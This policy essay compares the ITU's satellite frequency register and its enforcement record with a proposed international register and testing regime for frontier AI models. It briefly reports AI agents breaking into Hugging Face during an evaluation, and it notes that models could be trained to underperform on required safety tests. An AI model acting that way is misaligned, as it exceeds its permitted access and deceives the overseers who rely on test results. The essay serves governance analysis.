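The ITU's frequency register works because governments want entries in it. An entry gives a satellite some protection from interference, so governments file early, and they often claim more than they will use. A register of AI models could copy much of the procedure, but an AI developer would get no comparable benefit from an entry and would have several reasons to avoid one.

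### One constellation's route through the register

The Radiocommunication Bureau maintains the Master Register, a database of frequency assignments, which are governments' permissions for stations to use particular frequencies. SATRC (2025), a council of South Asian regulators, describes it as the definitive record. According to ITU's *Guidance for Notification for terrestrial services*, governments must notify the Bureau of any assignment that may cause interference to another country's stations or receive interference from them. Article 11 of the Radio Regulations exempts some very common equipment, such as individual ship radios (ITU).

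CTC-1, a Chinese plan for 96,714 satellites, is at the start of this process. China filed it in late December 2025, and the papers already included a detailed coordination request, according to ISS Tracker's *China files ITU paperwork for megaconstellations totaling nearly 200,000 satellites*. A constellation like this one has to go through these steps:

| Step | Provision | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
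| The government files its plans | Article 9 | At most seven years before planned use, and preferably at least two |
| The Bureau examines and publishes the coordination request | Nos. 9.34 to 9.38 | Four months |
| Other governments object | No. 9.52 | Four months from publication |
| The government notifies the assignments for recording | Article 11 | Within seven years of the first filing |
| The operator brings the frequencies into use | Nos. 11.44 and 11.44C | Within the same seven years |
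| The operator launches the rest of the constellation | Resolution 35 | Two, five and seven years after that period ends |

Only a government can file, so a satellite company first has to persuade its national regulator. The Bureau's examination is mostly technical. Its staff check that the frequencies fit the table in Article 5 and that the power levels are within the limits, and they identify whose networks the new one might disturb. They don't check whether the applicant can pay for the satellites.

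The governments concerned then negotiate directly. They might agree that two constellations will not transmit to the same area on the same frequency at once. For most disputes between constellations, a government that does not reply within four months counts as unaffected. If the talks fail, the filing government can still ask the Bureau to record the assignment under No. 11.41, but its operator must stop any harmful interference to the networks it failed to coordinate with.

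The fees are set by ITU Council Decision 482, not the Radio Regulations. They are usually tens of thousands of Swiss francs per filing, and higher for complicated constellations, which is a trivial cost for a company planning thousands of satellites. Each member state gets one free publication a year. The Bureau can cancel a filing if nobody pays.

The "bringing into use" test is easy to meet. In a 2019 proposal, India argued that one satellite in one of the planned orbits should still be enough for a whole constellation, if it stayed there for at least 90 days. That is still the rule for the main communication services. The seven years for CTC-1 would end in late December 2032, and a single satellite could preserve the claim to all 96,714 satellites.

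The 2019 radio conference added deployment milestones for constellations in certain frequency bands. According to ITU's *Non geostationary satellite systems*, operators must launch 10% of a constellation within two years of the end of the seven-year period, 50% within five years and all of it within seven. If the milestones apply to CTC-1, its operator would need:

- 9,672 satellites in orbit by the end of 2034
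- 48,357 by the end of 2037
- all 96,714 by the end of 2039

An operator that misses a milestone can keep part of its claim. If it misses the first, the Bureau reduces the constellation's recorded size to at most ten times the number of satellites launched. If CTC-1 had 500 satellites in orbit at the end of 2034, China could keep a claim to 5,000.

### Why governments file

An assignment that passes the Bureau's examination under No. 11.31 gains a "right to international recognition". As the ITU explains, this means other governments must take it into account when they make their own assignments, to avoid harmful interference.

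This is valuable because a satellite can't work properly if a stronger signal drowns out its own. Filing early also helps, because later applicants have to coordinate with networks already in the queue. That gives the earlier filer a better bargaining position, even though the ITU's rules of procedure give no formal priority to whoever files first. A filing therefore has some value years before the satellite exists, even if nobody ever builds it.

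The register's benefits are also mutual. China wants other countries to protect its satellites, and in return it has to protect theirs. An operator that ignored other entries would risk interference with its own network, even if the ITU never punished it.

### Satellites that exist only on paper

For decades, governments have exploited the value of filing early. In the late 1980s Tonga, which had no satellites, filed for 16 positions in geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above the same point on the equator. After larger countries objected, Tonga settled for six and leased some of them to foreign companies.

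These claims have grown much larger since 2011, when the ITU began receiving filings for constellations of hundreds or thousands of satellites. Andrew Falle and colleagues, in *Science* in 2023, counted more than a million satellites in filings made between 2017 and 2022. Rwanda alone filed for more than 300,000 in September 2021, under the name Cinnamon. The seven-year limit on that filing expires in September 2028.

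China's filings of December 2025 covered about 203,000 satellites, more than ten times the number then working in orbit. Most belong to the twin constellations CTC-1 and CTC-2. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, called these the largest constellation filings on record, but Rwanda's was larger. Cameron Hill, in *Weekly Wrap*, found that the Chinese institute behind the filings had been registered only on 30 December and had no website.

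Probably nobody plans to launch all of these satellites soon. Grey (2026) argued in *The 200,000-Satellite Filing* that the scale alone rules out a near-term deployment plan. According to Altagrove's *China with recent ITU filings for 200000 satellites calls for greater transparency*, China's radio authorities responded that it is a routine international requirement to file two to seven years before launch. They are correct about the procedure, but this doesn't explain why one institute needs 193,428 satellites. Both sides could be right if China wants to launch some of them and has filed for many more to keep its options open.

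Speculative filings use up the Bureau's time and force serious operators to coordinate with networks that may never exist. Around 2000 the backlog was so long that applicants waited years for the Bureau to publish requests it should have published within months. When the Bureau is late, No. 9.38 only requires it to tell governments so periodically and explain why.

Members have tried several ways to deter filings for satellite networks that reserve spectrum but never get built, such as charging processing fees and requiring filers to name the manufacturer and launch company. De Selding reported in *International regulators adopt deployment-milestone regulations for satellite constellations* that regulators hoped the milestones would filter out such networks. The Bureau also cancels entries. In one broadcasting plan, it must do so if a government does not confirm within 30 days, after a reminder,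 that its station is in use (ITU). But the milestones come late. Rwanda will face its first in 2030, nine years after it filed, if its constellation has at least one working satellite by then.

### The same fields for an AI model

Below is one way to adapt the register to the sample obligation to notify and test.

| Field | Satellite network | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Who notifies | The government, for the operator | The host state, using information that the developer must supply |
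| What triggers a notice | A plan to use certain frequencies | A planned release, or preferably an earlier event such as a large training run |
| What the notice discloses | Frequencies, orbits, power, areas served | Developer, model name, where training took place, amount of computation, tests and results |
| Who examines it | The Radiocommunication Bureau, using the filing alone | A national testing body with access to the model; the register checks that the notice is complete |
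| What changes require a new notice | New technical characteristics | Further training that noticeably improves the model |
| What ends the entry | Failure to use the frequencies | Deletion of the model, not merely its withdrawal from sale |
| What the registrant gains | Recognition and protection from interference | Nothing, unless governments add a benefit |

The first field works well for both, since ITU treaties already bind governments rather than companies. Two states might both be responsible if a developer in one country rents computers in another. A simple rule would require the developer's home state to notify and the other state to supply any missing information. Legislation differs on which companies have duties. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that California's current law and New York's RAISE Act cover only developers, while an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, also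 covered the companies that supply the computing power.

Developers should have to disclose less about a model than operators disclose about a satellite. The ITU publishes a satellite's technical details because other operators need them to plan around it. Rival developers don't need to know how a model was trained, and publishing the details would help them catch up. The notice could leave out the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its code and its training data. Even a short list of unreleased models and their locations would interest spies, so the register would need much better security than a public frequency database.

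The two registers differ most in how they examine filings. A Bureau engineer can calculate from a filing whether a signal will exceed a power limit, but an examiner has to run an AI model to find out whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. This often means switching off some of the model's safeguards, and it requires staff who know what to look for.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, tries to divide this work between companies and government. Developers design their own risk management and must disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies get some power to check their claims. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) support this approach but say the state needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models. An international register could likewise rely on national examiners, with the ITU or another secretariat checking only that each notice was complete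 and on time. The obvious weakness is that the United States and China would each be examining their own companies' models.

The form's definitions can also exclude important events. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. California decided that the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

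### Would a 10^26 trigger catch frontier models?

The easiest trigger to specify is an amount of computation. SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the National Law Review, the law covers any developer that has trained or begun to train such a model, and its strictest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

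A computation threshold has several advantages. A developer can estimate how much computation a model will need before training starts, but can't measure the model's abilities until it exists. The threshold also spares small companies and universities. An inspector could in principle check the developer's figure from the number of chips and how long they ran. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs around 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in training, so 10,000 of them would need about 290 days to reach 10^26 operations.

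In December 2026, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that had pushed the frontier of capability. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, adds that many used far fewer. If the sample obligation had applied California's threshold to each model, most of a leading developer's 2026 releases would have needed neither a notice nor a test.

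The count seems to include the later stages of training as well as the first. LessWrong user backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic clarified this on social media, and calls the disclosure "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on checking computation. If a frontier model needs less computation, a secret project can use a smaller data centre, which is harder to find.

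Vladimir Nesov replied to backslashN that "most" does not rule out the largest Claude models having used more than 10^26. If they did, the threshold would still have covered Anthropic's most capable models, which are probably the most important ones for a safety regime to cover. California's law would also have covered Anthropic as a company, because it applies to any developer with even one training run that large.

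Even so, the threshold would not stay useful for long. Nesov guesses that better methods introduced in 2026 let developers get about three times as much from the same computation. A threshold of 10^26 would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10^25 to cover equally capable models. If methods improved that much every year for the four years between ITU conferences, the threshold would have to fall by a factor of 81, to about 1.2 × 10^24. It might then also cover many ordinary commercial models, depending on how much computation their developers used.

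Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws on frontier AI assume that capability comes from larger pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training. Leading developers' pretraining results have kept improving, contrary to the paper's suggestion that this approach might be reaching its limits, but its criticism of the laws still applies. Developers also improve models through later training, and by letting them compute for longer before they answer, which adds nothing to the amount of computation used in training.

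Distillation causes a further problem. A developer can train a small model on a large one's answers, which gives it much of the large model's ability at low cost. Treaty drafters would have to decide whether the large model's computation counts toward the small one's total. If it does, a cheap customer-service model might need a notice. If it doesn't, developers could keep one large model in-house and sell only small ones that nobody has to report.

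California's legislators seem to have expected their definition to become outdated, but they made it hard to update. According to the California State Assembly, they removed a power that would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition by regulation. They instead told the Department of Technology to recommend changes each year, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027 (California Legislature). The European Union's AI Act is more flexible. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, but the European Commission can change the threshold and designate models below it.

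Another possible trigger is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on behalf of Anthropic but warned that loss misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that limits based on it would push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which it does not count. A register that used loss would have the same problems, and every developer would also have to measure it on the same text.

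The best trigger for the sample obligation probably combines computation and test results. Governments could use computation to decide which developers are large enough to cover, then require those developers to give notice of any model that matches the best registered models on agreed tests. A developer could still train a model to do badly on those tests, so examiners would sometimes have to run their own. A small company that made a frontier model with little computation would also escape the requirement until someone noticed the model's results. But most of Anthropic's 2026 frontier models would no longer be exempt merely because they were efficient.

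### Models that stay inside the company

Kaplan's charts included three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, that Anthropic had not released by early December. According to 凤凰网, the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. The sample obligation starts at release, so none of the three would have required a notice.

Unreleased models matter because developers can use them to write code and do AI research, and because an agent running inside a company can still reach the outside world. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were taking part in an internal evaluation. Someone could also steal an unreleased model's weights. A register that listed models only once they were released would cover products fairly well but the most capable models poorly.

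California's law goes a little further. Large developers must send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their frontier models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule (California Legislature). The public does not see these summaries, and developers write the assessments themselves, but the state gets some information before a model is released.

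An ITU-style register could require a first notice when a covered developer starts a large training run, a second when it begins to use the model for real work inside the company, and a third before release. The first notice would need very little detail. The second should include the main test results, since by then the developer's own staff or agents depend on the model. This sequence would resemble the satellite procedure, in which a government files its plans early and supplies the details later. It would also create much more paperwork, because developers train many experimental models that they soon discard. Requiring the first notice only for training runs above a minimum size would exclude most of these.

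Some people would drop the per-model entry. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log all of its computing work, including chip-hours, purpose and the model involved, so that auditors could check what share goes into making AI more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20% when companies agree to slow down. They say their basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to mislabel their work, but extra measures could limit the error to about 6%.

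This approach would cover internal models without having to define them. It is also far more intrusive than a register, because auditors would see a company's entire research programme. Anthropic has offered some of this voluntarily. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also promises there to admit outside evaluators. A company can stop publishing such figures whenever it likes, so they cannot replace a legal duty, but they show that a developer can collect the data.

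### Existing registers and proposals

Several governments already collect notices about AI models. Since 2022, China has required companies to file details of certain recommendation algorithms with its internet regulator, and in 2023 it extended the filing system to generative AI services for the public. The generative AI rules exempt systems that companies do not offer to the Chinese public. In the European Union, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the systemic-risk threshold, or of learning that it will. In the United States, an executive order of October 2023 created a federal reporting rule with a threshold of 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

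Both the main host states have made developers report to their own governments, at least for a time, but they have no agreement to pass any of the information on.

Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national registry for large AI models in 2023. Developers would confidentially tell the government about each model's size, training and capabilities. Like the sample obligation, the proposal is modest, because registration would give officials information without requiring them to approve the model. National registries like this could supply the notices for an international registry, as national frequency records do for the ITU.

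In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, published the same year, Robert Trager and colleagues made a more ambitious proposal for an international organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions rather than individual companies or models. A country would pass if its rules and enforcement met agreed standards. Other countries could then refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and refuse to export AI chips to them. The organisation would have less to examine than it would under a model-by-model register, and the threat of trade restrictions would give countries a reason to take part, which most registry proposals lack.

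### What would make developers register?

Radio operators need each other's restraint because their signals can interfere, but two AI models can run in neighbouring buildings without affecting each other. If China trained an unregistered model, American models would still work normally. The United States might worry about what the Chinese model could do, but registering its own models would not protect it from that.

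An unregistered model is also harder to detect than an undeclared transmitter. Satellites and electricity records can reveal a large data centre, but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. After training, the weights fit on a few storage drives, and the owner can run the model in another country.

As a result, an AI register would probably have too few entries rather than too many, a problem that milestones and cancellations wouldn't fix. The designers would need ways to find unregistered models, such as protection for employees who report them, records of chip sales and inspections of large data centres.

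Access to chips is the strongest substitute for the benefit of an ITU entry. A few companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Europe make most of the advanced chips and the machines that produce them. Their governments could allow large exports only to countries that registered their frontier models. This might work on a country that wanted to become a host state. It would do little to make the United States comply, because the US government controls many of the exports. It would also strengthen China's existing reasons to make its own chips, and developers could keep using the chips they already own.

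If registration did give access to chips, the satellite register's problem could recur. Governments would have a reason to register training runs they might never carry out, to claim a larger share of chips. Milestones would then help. For instance, a developer could lose half its allocation if it had not started the run within a year.

Market access gives more countries some leverage. If the European Union or India banned sales of unregistered models, a developer would have to weigh the cost of filing a notice against the loss of millions of customers. An entry in the register would then be worth money, as it is for a satellite operator that wants to sell broadband. Many developers would probably comply, since they already adapt their products to European law. But a ban would put little pressure on developers that give away a model's weights or use the model only internally, because they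 have no sales of the model to lose. The ban would also have to cover services built on an unregistered model, or the developer could sell those instead.

Governments could also offer domestic benefits to developers that had properly registered and tested a model, such as eligibility for public contracts or some protection from lawsuits. These benefits would be easier to introduce than trade restrictions, but legal protection based on a weak test could make developers less cautious.

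The most plausible benefit of a register for the United States and China is that each would receive the other's notices. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to notify each other before launching long-range missiles, even though neither trusted the other, because both wanted to avoid mistaking a test for an attack. The United States could similarly give notice of its new models in exchange for Chinese notices. The exchange would be useful only if each side could check that the other was not leaving out its best models, and it would need only two participants rather than all 194 ITU members. ITU staff could receive the notices under a separate treaty, but the two governments might prefer to send them directly, since ITU members spent seven years on a much easier registry for satellite loans without reaching a decision.

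## What happens when a state breaks ITU rules?

The ITU can find that a government has broken the Radio Regulations, ask it to stop and publicise the case, but it cannot fine the government, expel it or switch off its transmitter. Most governments still follow the rules in everyday radio use because they need their neighbours to do the same. That incentive was too weak in two long disputes, over Starlink terminals in Iran and jamming from Russia, and years of rulings have changed very little.

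### From a complaint to a conference

Suppose aircraft over Latvia lose their satellite navigation signals because of a transmitter in Russia. The Radio Regulations give Latvia a procedure with five stages:

1. Latvia's regulator contacts Russia's directly and reports the frequency, time, strength and direction of the interference, using a standard form. Russia must acknowledge the report by the quickest means available. Because the signal protects lives, Russia must also investigate promptly and fix the problem.
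2. If this fails, Latvia can ask the Radiocommunication Bureau for help. Its staff write to Russia, help to identify the source and arrange meetings. They depend on national monitoring stations for measurements.
3. The Bureau reports to the Radio Regulations Board, which can find that Russia has broken a rule and urge it to stop.
4. Latvia can ask the Board to have the case published on a dedicated ITU webpage.
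5. The Board can include the case in its report to the next World Radiocommunication Conference, where delegates may clarify or tighten the rule.

The Board's twelve members are radio specialists whom the Plenipotentiary Conference elects by region. They work part-time and normally meet up to four times a year, for about a week each time. Under Article 14 of the ITU Constitution, they serve as "custodians of an international public trust" rather than as national representatives, and must stay out of decisions that directly concern their own governments. They try to agree unanimously, but if they can't, a decision needs the support of two-thirds of the members (eight votes).

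The same article lets the Board consider matters that its ordinary rules of procedure cannot resolve. The Board has relied on this clause in its hardest cases. But when Iran complained in 2026 about damage that the United States and Israel had done to its telecommunications infrastructure, the Board concluded that the matter was outside its mandate. Iran then took the subject to the Doha conference. *Iran hails ITU resolution on wartime damage to telecommunications infrastructure* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV, reports that Iran had proposed the resolution. Members can use an ITU Resolution to express disapproval, but not to order anyone to pay compensation.

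### Arbitration

If a government takes a dispute to arbitration under Article 56 of the Constitution, Article 41 of the Convention gives each side three months to appoint an arbitrator, and those two choose a third. The three arbitrators' decision is final and binds both governments.

A government can stall arbitration by never appointing its arbitrator. A separate treaty, the Optional Protocol on the Compulsory Settlement of Disputes, fixes this by letting the Secretary-General make the appointment at the other side's request. But the protocol applies only between states that have joined it, and most ITU members have not.

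No government appears to have ever taken an ITU dispute to arbitration by either route. The Board is cheaper than arbitration and already has the technical knowledge. A government that ignores the Board might also ignore an arbitrator, since the ITU has no more power to enforce an award than a Board decision.

### What a state can lose

| What the state does | The most the ITU can do |
|---|---|
| Fails to show that it still uses its recorded frequencies | Cancel the register entry |
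| Misses a launch milestone for a satellite constellation | Reduce the constellation's recorded size |
| Falls two years behind on its contributions | Suspend its vote until it pays |
| Causes harmful interference | Find a breach, urge it to stop and publicise the case |
| Lets a satellite operator serve a country that has not authorised the service | The same |

The first two penalties have real effects. In July 2026 the Board told the Bureau to delete a Chinese satellite network, BLMIT-1, after China ignored a request for proof of operation and two reminders (ITU, *Résumé des décisions de la 102ème réunion*, 2026). Regulators later gave the European company Open Cosmos more time to launch its broadband network but halved the network's size (Space Intel Report, *ITU Radio Regulations Board*, 3 November).

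These penalties remove a benefit that the ITU provides, and they apply mostly to paperwork and unused spectrum. The treaties contain no penalty for jamming a neighbour and no procedure for expelling a member, although in 1973 delegates voted to exclude South Africa's government from ITU conferences because of apartheid.

### Starlink terminals in Iran

Starlink is the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX. Norway filed the satellite systems in this case with the ITU on behalf of itself and the United States, so Norway has the main legal responsibility for them.

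The Radio Regulations forbid private transmitters without a licence from the government of the country concerned. Resolution 22 of the radio conference also requires the government that filed a satellite system to limit the system's terminals, "to the extent practicable", to countries that have authorised them. Iran had not authorised Starlink, but people were bringing terminals into the country and using them.

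ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services* contains the Board's conclusions from each meeting. The Board first considered Iran's complaint about Starlink in March 2023 and asked for evidence. Iran then showed that a terminal inside the country could connect to the internet abroad. In October 2023 the Board found a "direct contravention" of the rules and asked Norway and the United States to have the terminals disabled immediately. The trade press reported the decision on 27 October (de Selding, in *International regulators ask US, Norway to ‘immediately disable’ Starlink service in Iran*).

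The dispute then turned to whether Starlink could practicably prevent use in Iran. Norway and the United States said that Starlink's contracts already prohibited it, and that an operator could not realistically check the location of every terminal. The Board was not persuaded, because terminals in Iran triggered a warning message in English and Persian. Starlink had also cut off unauthorised users in other countries, including more than 2,500 terminals in one area. It had disabled the terminals that the Iranian government identified, but the government said it could not find them all.

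The Board seems to have been right about the facts, since an operator that can show a local warning evidently has some idea where its customers are. Its legal argument was weaker. In July 2025 the Board acknowledged that the duty to use every available means, including remote disabling, was "implied" rather than explicit. Later that year, Norway said it would not impose the Board's decisions on the operator without an explicit requirement. The United States argued that the Board was exceeding its mandate.

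In January 2026, Iran's ambassador in Geneva wrote to the ITU's Secretary-General asking for immediate action. He claimed that "terrorist groups" had used Starlink to coordinate sabotage during recent protests, according to ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026). Many people outside Iran regard Starlink terminals as a way around state censorship and may be glad that the Board's requests failed. But a procedure that works only against unpopular services, or for popular governments, would be a poor basis for AI rules.

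In March 2026 the Board found that Norway was not complying, but concluded that it had no authority to suspend Starlink's frequency assignments for this kind of breach. By the Board's next meeting in July, neither Norway nor the United States had replied. The Board repeated its requests and noted that the case had made no progress since March 2023. Norway lost no register entries, although China had lost one for ignoring the Bureau's letters.

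The Board plans to raise the problem at the 2027 radio conference, where Russia may support a stricter rule. In October 2026 Boris Vasilyev, a Russian foreign ministry official, called for ITU decisions against the use of Starlink to interfere in other countries' affairs (Sputnik, *ITU Decisions Needed Amid Interference Via Starlink in Internal Affairs*, 2026). The United States would presumably resist such a rule and could decline to accept it.

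### Jamming from Russia

Luxembourg, France, the Netherlands, Sweden and Ukraine complained that interference from Russia had jammed GPS signals, endangered air traffic control and interrupted children's television channels. On 1 July 2024 the ITU published the Board's call for Russia to stop any deliberate interference immediately. Advanced Television's *EU satellites disrupted by Russia* (2024) names Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, as one source of the interference.

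The satellite operators' complaint was not among the harmful interference cases the Board considered in July 2026. This could mean that the interference had stopped or that the governments no longer expected the Board to help.

Interference with satellite navigation is better documented. According to ITU's *Harmful Interference to Radio Navigation Satellite Service*, measurements had traced the signals to Russian territory by March 2025. In July 2025 the Board noted that Russia was causing the interference deliberately to protect its own infrastructure. It said that a war between two countries could not justify putting lives at risk in others. (Russia might answer that Article 48 of the Constitution protects military radio.)

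Russia and Lithuania met in March 2026. That month the Board noted that the interference now also affected lower altitudes and that interference to mobile phone networks had increased in some areas. In July, Lithuania was still regularly detecting jamming and false navigation signals, and Russia had not answered its reports.

Russia still uses the procedure, though. At the same July meeting, it complained that someone in Ukraine had been deliberately jamming its Yamal 402 satellite since January 2025, and the Board urged Ukraine to comply with the rules. Russia evidently wants protection for its own satellites, but it seems to value its defences at home more than its neighbours' navigation.

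Iran has made complaints and has also been the subject of them. In March 2010, after a complaint from France, the Board called on Iran to stop jamming European satellites that carried the BBC's Persian television service. Broadcasters reported further jamming from Iran over the next two years.

The Board's procedure worked better when Jordan and Egypt complained about interference with satellite navigation. Israel said at first that it could find no matching source. The Bureau arranged meetings on 10 July 2025, and Israel then agreed to transmit only when there was an imminent, verifiable threat to life or critical infrastructure, and for no more than 15 minutes at a time. By November the Board had heard of no new complaints.

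Israel kept the right to transmit in an emergency, and its neighbours got most of what they wanted. This is good evidence that the Bureau can help governments that are willing to settle, but weaker evidence of what it could achieve with a government that refuses to reply.

### Why most governments comply anyway

The Board's cases are an unrepresentative sample, because governments bring it the disputes they have failed to settle themselves. A telephone call and an engineer are usually enough to fix a badly adjusted transmitter. Compliance is hard to quantify because nobody can easily count the breaches that regulators fix this way, let alone those that never happen.

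States' main reason to comply is reciprocity. If two neighbouring countries broadcast on different channels, one could gain listeners by moving a powerful station onto the other's channel, but the other could do the same in return. If the move is worth $10 million in the first year, and retaliation then costs $15 million a year, eight months of retaliation would wipe out the gain. Because the countries will remain neighbours, the losses could continue for many years.

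Operators want channels free of interference even if their government doesn't care about the treaty. An airline, for instance, needs its radios to work in every country it flies to, so it has good reason to report interference and to press its own regulator to follow the frequency plan.

National regulators handle most individual offenders through licensing. They can fine a company, withdraw its licence or seize its equipment. In 2013, for example, the US Federal Communications Commission needed no international body to propose a fine of $31,875 for a driver whose GPS jammer had disrupted a system at Newark airport.

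Reciprocity can fail in peacetime too. Italian FM radio stations have interfered with those of neighbouring countries for years. ITU (2024) and ITU (2025) each recorded no improvement in the FM band since the previous year. In July 2026 the Board said that Italy's difficulties came from its own decision not to follow the 1984 frequency plan, rather than from uncooperative neighbours. To end the interference, Italy would have to shut down stations that people already listen to, which is probably harder politically than receiving another critical letter from the ITU.

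The political scientist Stephen Krasner found a similarly mixed record when he compared several areas of communications in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991). Governments had built lasting rules for sharing spectrum, where they all needed some agreement, but not for cross-border broadcasting, where they disagreed about basic principles and the stronger states did as they pleased. Starlink in Iran looks more like the broadcasting case, although the legal dispute is about radio licences.

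Scholars disagree more widely about what high compliance with treaties proves. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states break treaties mostly because the text is unclear, because they lack the capacity to comply, or because change takes time. On this view, clearer rules and technical help do more good than sanctions. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that compliance is often high only because treaties require little that states would not have done anyway. They argued that deeper commitments need stronger enforcement.

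Radio fits the second argument fairly well, since complying with most of the rules also protects a government's own services. The first argument explains part of the Starlink case, where the text was unclear. But three years of clarification from the Board did not produce compliance, so I doubt the wording was the main problem.

### If a developer skipped the test

Suppose a treaty contained the sample obligation to notify and test, and the United States let a developer release a frontier model without doing either. Other governments would easily spot the missing notification by comparing the developer's announcement with the register. A release to a few customers would be harder to spot.

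States would find it much harder to detect a bad AI safety test than a jamming signal. Lithuania can measure jamming from its own territory, but Kenya could not judge an American safety test without access to the model or a detailed report. A notice might say that the developer had tested whether the model would help with cyberattacks, but not how hard the developer had tried to elicit that help.

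It is also unclear who a breach would harm. If criminals used the untested model to break into a Kenyan bank, Kenya still might not have a case. It would need to show that testing would have made a difference, and the sample obligation does not stop a developer from releasing a model that does badly in testing. Most breaches would harm nobody in particular and would only make an accident somewhere slightly more likely.

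Kenya could do little to retaliate, because it has no frontier models of its own to leave off the register. In the radio example, retaliation cost the offender $15 million a year. Here, retaliation by almost any country except China would cost the United States close to nothing. China could stop sending its own notices to the United States. It could also stop testing its models, but that would endanger people in China as well.

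The ITU's slow pace would also be a problem for AI rules. The Board took seven months from first considering the Starlink complaint to finding a breach, and another 29 months to conclude that it could not suspend the frequencies. If leading developers released three new models a year, about nine would come out in those 36 months.

Better drafting could fix some of this. A treaty could set a deadline for answering complaints and let a board order a developer to withdraw a model from its online service until the model passed the required tests. It should say that the host state must enforce the order, so that no government could repeat Norway's argument. This would work for models that run on the developer's own computers, but not for models that customers have already downloaded, because the developer can't recall them.

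### Could the penalties come from outside the ITU?

A supporter of the ITU could argue that the organization doesn't need its own penalties. Countries already punish most radio offenders under national law, and could do the same to AI developers. Under its AI Act, for instance, the European Union can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

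This answer works well when a developer disobeys its own government, but poorly when the government accepts the breach. Norway had a company it could regulate, and the Board had asked it to act, but it chose not to impose the request. A foreign regulator could still fine an American developer that did business in its market, but it would be enforcing its own country's law, with or without an ITU treaty.

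Export controls and import bans could put pressure on the government itself. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricts trade in those chemicals with countries outside the treaty. An AI treaty could similarly allow its parties to refuse to import models from a host state, or to export training chips to it, if a board found that the state had broken the rules.

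The board's finding would then matter more than it does for radio, because several governments could act on it and the offender would have more trouble dismissing the ban as protectionism. But the board would need access to technical evidence, and each party would have to carry out its threat even if its own companies depended on the model. A government that disputes the Board's authority to ask for Starlink terminals to be disabled also seems unlikely to accept a board whose findings could close foreign markets to its companies.

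Pressure from outside the ITU can also disrupt cooperation. The European Commission has opened infringement proceedings against Italy, which can lead to court-ordered fines. France told the Board that Italy had temporarily suspended talks between the two countries on FM frequencies because of the proceedings. The Board replied that the proceedings did not release Italy from its ITU obligations. An AI treaty with trade penalties would need a similar rule requiring a host state to keep sending notices of new models while it contested a sanction.

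## Would the military exemption in the ITU Constitution carry over to AI?

Article 48 of the ITU Constitution lets governments run their military radio almost entirely as they like. It covers radio equipment, so it would exempt very few military AI models from an ITU rule. But governments have had this freedom over radio for more than a century, and they would almost certainly want something similar for AI. The scope of an AI rule would then depend heavily on how that exemption was worded.

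### The three clauses of Article 48

Under the first clause of the exemption, member states "retain their entire freedom with regard to military radio installations". Article 6, which obliges members to obey the ITU's treaties, does not apply to services covered by the exemption.

The other two clauses limit this freedom. Military installations must, "so far as possible", follow the rules on helping in case of distress, preventing harmful interference, and using suitable frequencies and types of signal. If they carry messages for the public, or take part in another service that the Administrative Regulations govern, they must "in general" follow the rules for that service.

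A navy can therefore run a secret radio link without permission, but it should try not to interfere with a fishing boat's distress call. If the navy's station also handles private telephone calls, the ordinary rules for those calls apply. Both clauses are qualified, so a government that jams navigation signals to stop drones can say that it could not avoid the interference.

The arrangement dates from the Berlin radiotelegraph convention of 1906, when navies were among the main users of radio. Governments kept full liberty over naval and military stations, but the stations had to avoid disturbing others, give priority to distress calls and follow the ordinary rules when serving the public. The ITU's 1982 treaty referred to the installations of "army, naval and air forces". The present article omits those words, and the treaties do not define a military radio installation.

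The 2015 radio conference noted that the military exemption does not cover stations that governments use for non-military purposes, so a police network would not normally qualify. The case is harder when a private owner sells satellite capacity to an army, and the ITU's answer has depended on how the government uses the frequencies rather than on who owns the satellite.

### How governments have used it

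A government invokes Article 48 by telling the Radiocommunication Bureau that a frequency assignment is for military radio. Until 2022, this ended the Bureau's usual checks on whether the assignment was in use. The 2015 conference had concluded that once a government explicitly invoked Article 48, neither the Bureau nor the Radio Regulations Board could ask it for information in an investigation.

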